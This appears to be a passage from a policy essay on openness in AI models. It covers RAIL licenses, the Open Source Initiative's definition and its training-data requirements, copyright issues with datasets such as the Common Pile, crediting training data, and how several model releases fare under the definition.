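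McDuff and colleagues suggested public channels for reporting violations. They also suggested technical methods, such as giving a model a "fingerprint" that identifies its descendants or putting a hidden watermark in its output. Either method might help BigScience trace the marketing agency's posts to BLOOM, but someone would still have to find the posts and pay for a lawsuit. McDuff and colleagues also expected some developers to try to make their models perform badly in forbidden areas instead of relying on the license.

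Weinberg has opposed similar restrictions on 3D printers. In February 2026 he argued against bills in New York and Washington State that would require printers to detect gun parts and block them from being printed. He said that a printer cannot reliably tell a gun part from a harmless hinge, and that owners could easily modify the software to remove the check. He also thought it invasive to monitor everything people make with a general-purpose machine to prevent one use. Model weights raise much the same problems, since people can run them privately and fine-tune them to remove safeguards. A RAIL license does not by itself involve monitoring, but enforcing one consistently would require the developer to know a great deal about what users do.

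## The Open Source AI Definition and the question of training data

A developer can remove every restriction from a model's license and still keep the training data and code private. The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) attempt to settle what a developer must publish before calling a model open source. The OSI released version 1.0 in October 2024, after a year of taking drafts to workshops and talks from Pittsburgh to Dakar. Its chair, Tracy Hinds, hoped the definition would "drive a stake in the ground" for companies, researchers and policymakers. But Gall (2024) reported in *The Open Source AI Definition* that the definition had exposed the community's disagreements, including a particularly sharp one over training data.

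### What a developer must release

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* requires that anyone be free to use an AI system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it. To do this, people need the system in the "preferred form" for making changes, a test the OSI took from criterion 2 of its software definition. For a model, the preferred form has three parts.

The Open Source AI Definition requires developers to publish three things. The first is "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must explain where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it, including any data that must stay private. It must also list the data available publicly or from third parties, including for a fee, and where to get it. The second is the complete code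 for preparing the data and for training and running the system. The third is the parameters, including the weights.

The Open Source AI Definition requires a license approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) for code, and OSI-approved "terms" for data information and parameters. The OSI chose the looser word because it does not know whether copyright covers weights. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that, either way, developers must explicitly state that the parameters are freely available to all. The terms can require people to share modified versions under the same terms, as copyleft does, but they cannot restrict use.

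These requirements also apply to "open source weights". A developer who releases weights under that name must include the data information and the code used to produce them.

### Why a description can replace the data

The OSI does not require developers to publish all their training data, mainly because they can often train lawfully on data that they are not allowed to share. For example, a hospital might train a model on patient records but could not put them online. The OSI wants the hospital to describe its records well enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own.

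Copyright causes a similar problem with ordinary web pages. One participant in an Open Source Initiative forum thread about an earlier draft explained that EU law lets developers copy works for AI training, subject in many cases to an opt-out, but does not let them republish them. A developer could therefore train legally on a website but break the law by releasing the dataset. An article from All Things Open, which runs open source conferences, argued that requiring developers to publish training data would permanently limit open source AI to smaller datasets than its competitors use.

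Using only out-of-copyright works would not fully solve this, because copyright expires at different times in different countries. The forum participant gave the example of the first version of Mickey Mouse, which is in the public domain in the United States but still protected in Germany because of an 1892 treaty. A developer who posts a dataset online has to consider the law in every country where people can download it.

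Critics object that nobody can fully reproduce or inspect a model without its data. The OSI replies that requiring the data would limit open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained on open data, and that its software definition never required full reproducibility either. It also denies that training data is equivalent to source code. Volunteers who examined AI systems during the drafting thought the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a model than the data did.

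How persuasive this argument is depends on what someone wants to do with the model. A longtime member of Debian, a project that distributes free software, wrote in the same thread that retraining even a small model was far beyond a personal budget. Someone who can't afford to retrain a model modifies it by starting from its weights. A researcher who wants to know why the model behaves as it does has more reason to want the data, although the Debian member thought a good description might be more useful than the raw files.

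The same person mentioned that Debian asks whether a program's original author has an advantage because of something nobody else has. A developer who keeps the training data private clearly has that advantage. The OSI says outsiders should have the same ability as the original developers to make their own version, but a description of patient records cannot give them that ability. The OSI's practical argument, that a stricter rule would exclude medical models and much else, is stronger than its argument that people don't need the data.

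The OSI is also unclear about whether developers must release all the data they could share. Under its FAQ, developers must share open data and include all legally shareable data in the preferred form, but the definition requires only a list of public data and directions for finding it. Neither document clearly addresses a company that has the right to publish its own data but prefers to keep it secret. Such a company would presumably call the data unshareable, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

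### How the definition compares with Weinberg's proposal

Neither Weinberg nor the Engelberg Center appears to have helped draft the Open Source AI Definition or published a response to it. Weinberg sent his comment to the NTIA seven months before version 1.0 of the definition appeared, so it was not a response to the final text. The Open Source Initiative's selection of responses to the NTIA does not include his comment, but it covers only organizations.

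Still, the definition meets the main demand that Weinberg (2024) made of any such standard in *Licenses are Not Proxies for Openness in AI Models*. A developer cannot comply just by choosing the right license, but must also provide the data information and code. Every part must still be under approved terms. This is consistent with Weinberg's argument, since he never suggested that licenses were irrelevant.

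Nobody has the job of checking the rest. The OSI approves legal documents and has said it will not review individual AI systems, just as it does not review software projects. Deciding whether a skilled person could rebuild a model from a description of its data takes expertise, and experts might well disagree. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* welcomed the definition but argued that a compliance process would have to examine the systems themselves, as OSHWA's reviewers do with hardware.

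The OSI borrows one idea from open hardware when it compares training data that anyone can buy to a purchasable component in a hardware design. It has not adopted the stricter principle that Weinberg applied to the Uno Q, which would stop a company from withholding its own data merely because it preferred to.

### The Common Pile and the limits of open licenses

Some developers try to avoid the problem by training only on works that anyone may share. In June 2025, the research group EleutherAI and its collaborators released the Common Pile, a dataset of eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. More than half of it is computer code, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025). EleutherAI's earlier dataset, the Pile, included a collection of pirated books and went offline under pressure from rightsholders.

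In *The Common Pile V0.1*, Kandpal and colleagues (2025) trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the new dataset. They performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets. The niche that the OSI described as tiny can therefore produce useful models. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and these models are small, so the result does not show that open data would be enough for the most capable models.

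Weinberg (2025), in *Do Open Datasets Matter*, called the Common Pile an interesting effort but worried that people would take "openly licensed" to mean free of copyright problems. US courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, which requires no permission. If it is, a work's license makes no difference to the developer training the model. An openly licensed dataset is therefore legally useful only if training is not fair use, and in that case the developer must comply with the licenses' conditions.

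Most open licenses require users to at least credit the author, and some also have copyleft terms that cover adaptations. Nobody has settled whether a model is an adaptation of the text it was trained on. A developer who ignores these conditions because the dataset is "open" could be infringing copyright, just like one who used unlicensed text.

Some of the licenses will also be wrong. People upload works they do not own under open licenses, a practice known as license laundering. A website may also put one license on a whole collection without checking its contents. The Common Pile's curators reviewed licensing information for individual works to catch such cases, but no review of this size will catch them all. If only one token (a word or piece of a word) in a million had the wrong license, a trillion tokens of training text would still include a million that the developer had no permission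 to use.

Weinberg asked, without offering an answer, how many such tokens should spoil a dataset and whether it matters if Disney owns them. Open Future accepted his concerns and suggested that lawmakers would have to protect developers from liability for minor mistakes. It still valued the Common Pile as a principled attempt to share useful training data.

Requiring openly licensed training data therefore improves transparency more than it reduces legal risk. Outsiders can inspect the Common Pile, copy it and train on it, which is what critics of the OSAID want, but its developers cannot promise that a model trained on it will be free of copyright claims. Open licensing would also be expensive if the law required it for every model. In an August 2024 post about licensing deals with publishers, Weinberg said he thought fair use was both the better reading of the law and the better policy.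 He feared that only rich companies could train new models if they had to license everything.

Data can also be out of copyright without being open. Harvard's Institutional Books dataset has nearly a million scanned public domain books, but users must give their contact details and agree not to use it commercially or pass it on. Open Future defends these terms as a way to build a community around the data and to negotiate with large AI companies. Weinberg has complained that the Prusa license teaches people to ask permission for things in the public domain. The same objection could be made to Harvard's terms, although he hasn't commented on the dataset.

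### What it would mean to credit training data

Weinberg (2024) had examined the credit requirement a year earlier in a post titled *AI Attribution*. He imagined a developer who releases a model with a text file listing all three billion or so items in its training data. The file would literally give credit, but it is much less clear that a photographer would feel credited by one line among three billion, or that anyone would read the file.

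A better system might give more credit to the sources that mattered most. If a model writes a poem, the poems in its training data seem more important than the calculus exercises, but someone would have to decide how to rank the sources and whether to do it for each model or each output. Developers also use other models to sort and prepare training data, and it isn't obvious whether they should also credit the data used to train those models. Someone who fine-tunes Llama could not credit every source, because Meta has not published a full list.

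Weinberg also asked whether a writer whose work was used to train GPT-3.5, but not GPT-4, had still contributed to GPT-4. OpenAI has said that its work on GPT-3.5 helped it train GPT-4 more reliably, so its engineers would have learned from a model built partly on that writer's work. Few people would demand credit for so indirect a contribution, but the example shows how hard it is to say where the obligation to give credit should end.

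Later research supports his doubts about crediting the sources of a particular output. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports that images from models trained on large datasets often cannot be traced to particular training images because the connection itself has disappeared, which the researchers call "attribution decay". The study was about images, so the finding may not apply equally to text.

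Creative Commons has described a way to test how each source that a model consults while answering a question affects the answer. A developer removes one source at a time, runs the model again and sees how the answer changes. Even this quickly becomes expensive. Doing the same for training data would mean retraining the model without each source, and no developer could afford to do that billions of times.

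Crediting sources at the dataset level is much easier, since the developer can keep each author's name with the work. The OSAID's data information could provide some of this credit, although a list of websites might not name the people who wrote the pages.

### Four releases under the definition

OSI volunteers tested drafts of the definition on several models. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, passed, and the volunteers thought BLOOM would probably pass if BigScience changed its license. The results below for DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2 come from applying the text of version 1.0 to what the companies released.

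| Release | Data information | Code | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Full, with the data itself | Training and inference code | Open source license | Passes |
| BLOOM | Probably sufficient | Probably sufficient | RAIL license that forbids listed uses | Fails on its license |
| DeepSeek R1 | Too little to rebuild the dataset | No complete training code | MIT license | Fails on missing parts |
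| Llama 3.2 | Only a general description | No complete training code | License with forbidden uses and a limit of 700 million users | Fails on both |

Llama's user limit applies only to companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. They must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta can refuse. A startup that grows past the limit later doesn't need one, so the clause mainly lets Meta keep the model from its largest existing rivals.

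BLOOM fails because its license isn't approved. R1 has an approved license but fails on other requirements, so someone who checked only the license would accept it. The volunteers found that Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral also failed despite having standard open source licenses.

### Adoption and the alternative of grading

Only five of the models the volunteers examined passed outright: OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the research group LLM360. None was among the most capable models of 2024. The OSI stressed that these results were part of testing the definition, not certifications.

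The definition has supporters, but it has not become the common standard. The EU's exemption for open source models has its own conditions, which require less information about training data. Even the OSI's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, its account of a conference it helped run in October 2025, described openness in AI as "inconsistently understood", a year after version 1.0 was meant to establish the term's meaning.

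Other researchers would rather describe how open each part of a model is than give the whole release a pass or a fail. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* introduced a 2026 paper in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, that works toward a framework for openness in foundation models, large general-purpose models that people use to build other products. Its authors include Camille François of Columbia, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and collaborators from Mozilla and the OSI. The OSI's involvement suggests that at least some people there consider such a framework compatible with a fixed definition.

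Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, whose earlier article found that Llama's license was not open source, returned to the subject in *Unbundling AI Openness* (2026). They consider how openness affects goals such as accountability and national security, and argue that some trade-offs between these goals are unavoidable. For instance, publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers test it, but also makes the weights available to hostile governments. They also discuss how liability law could encourage developers to share more.

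Grading captures a difference that the OSAID does not. R1 and Llama 3.2 both fail the definition, but a company with a billion users needs permission to build on Llama 3.2 but not R1. For that company, the license matters more than the missing data. Neither release would much help a researcher looking for copyrighted books in the training set.
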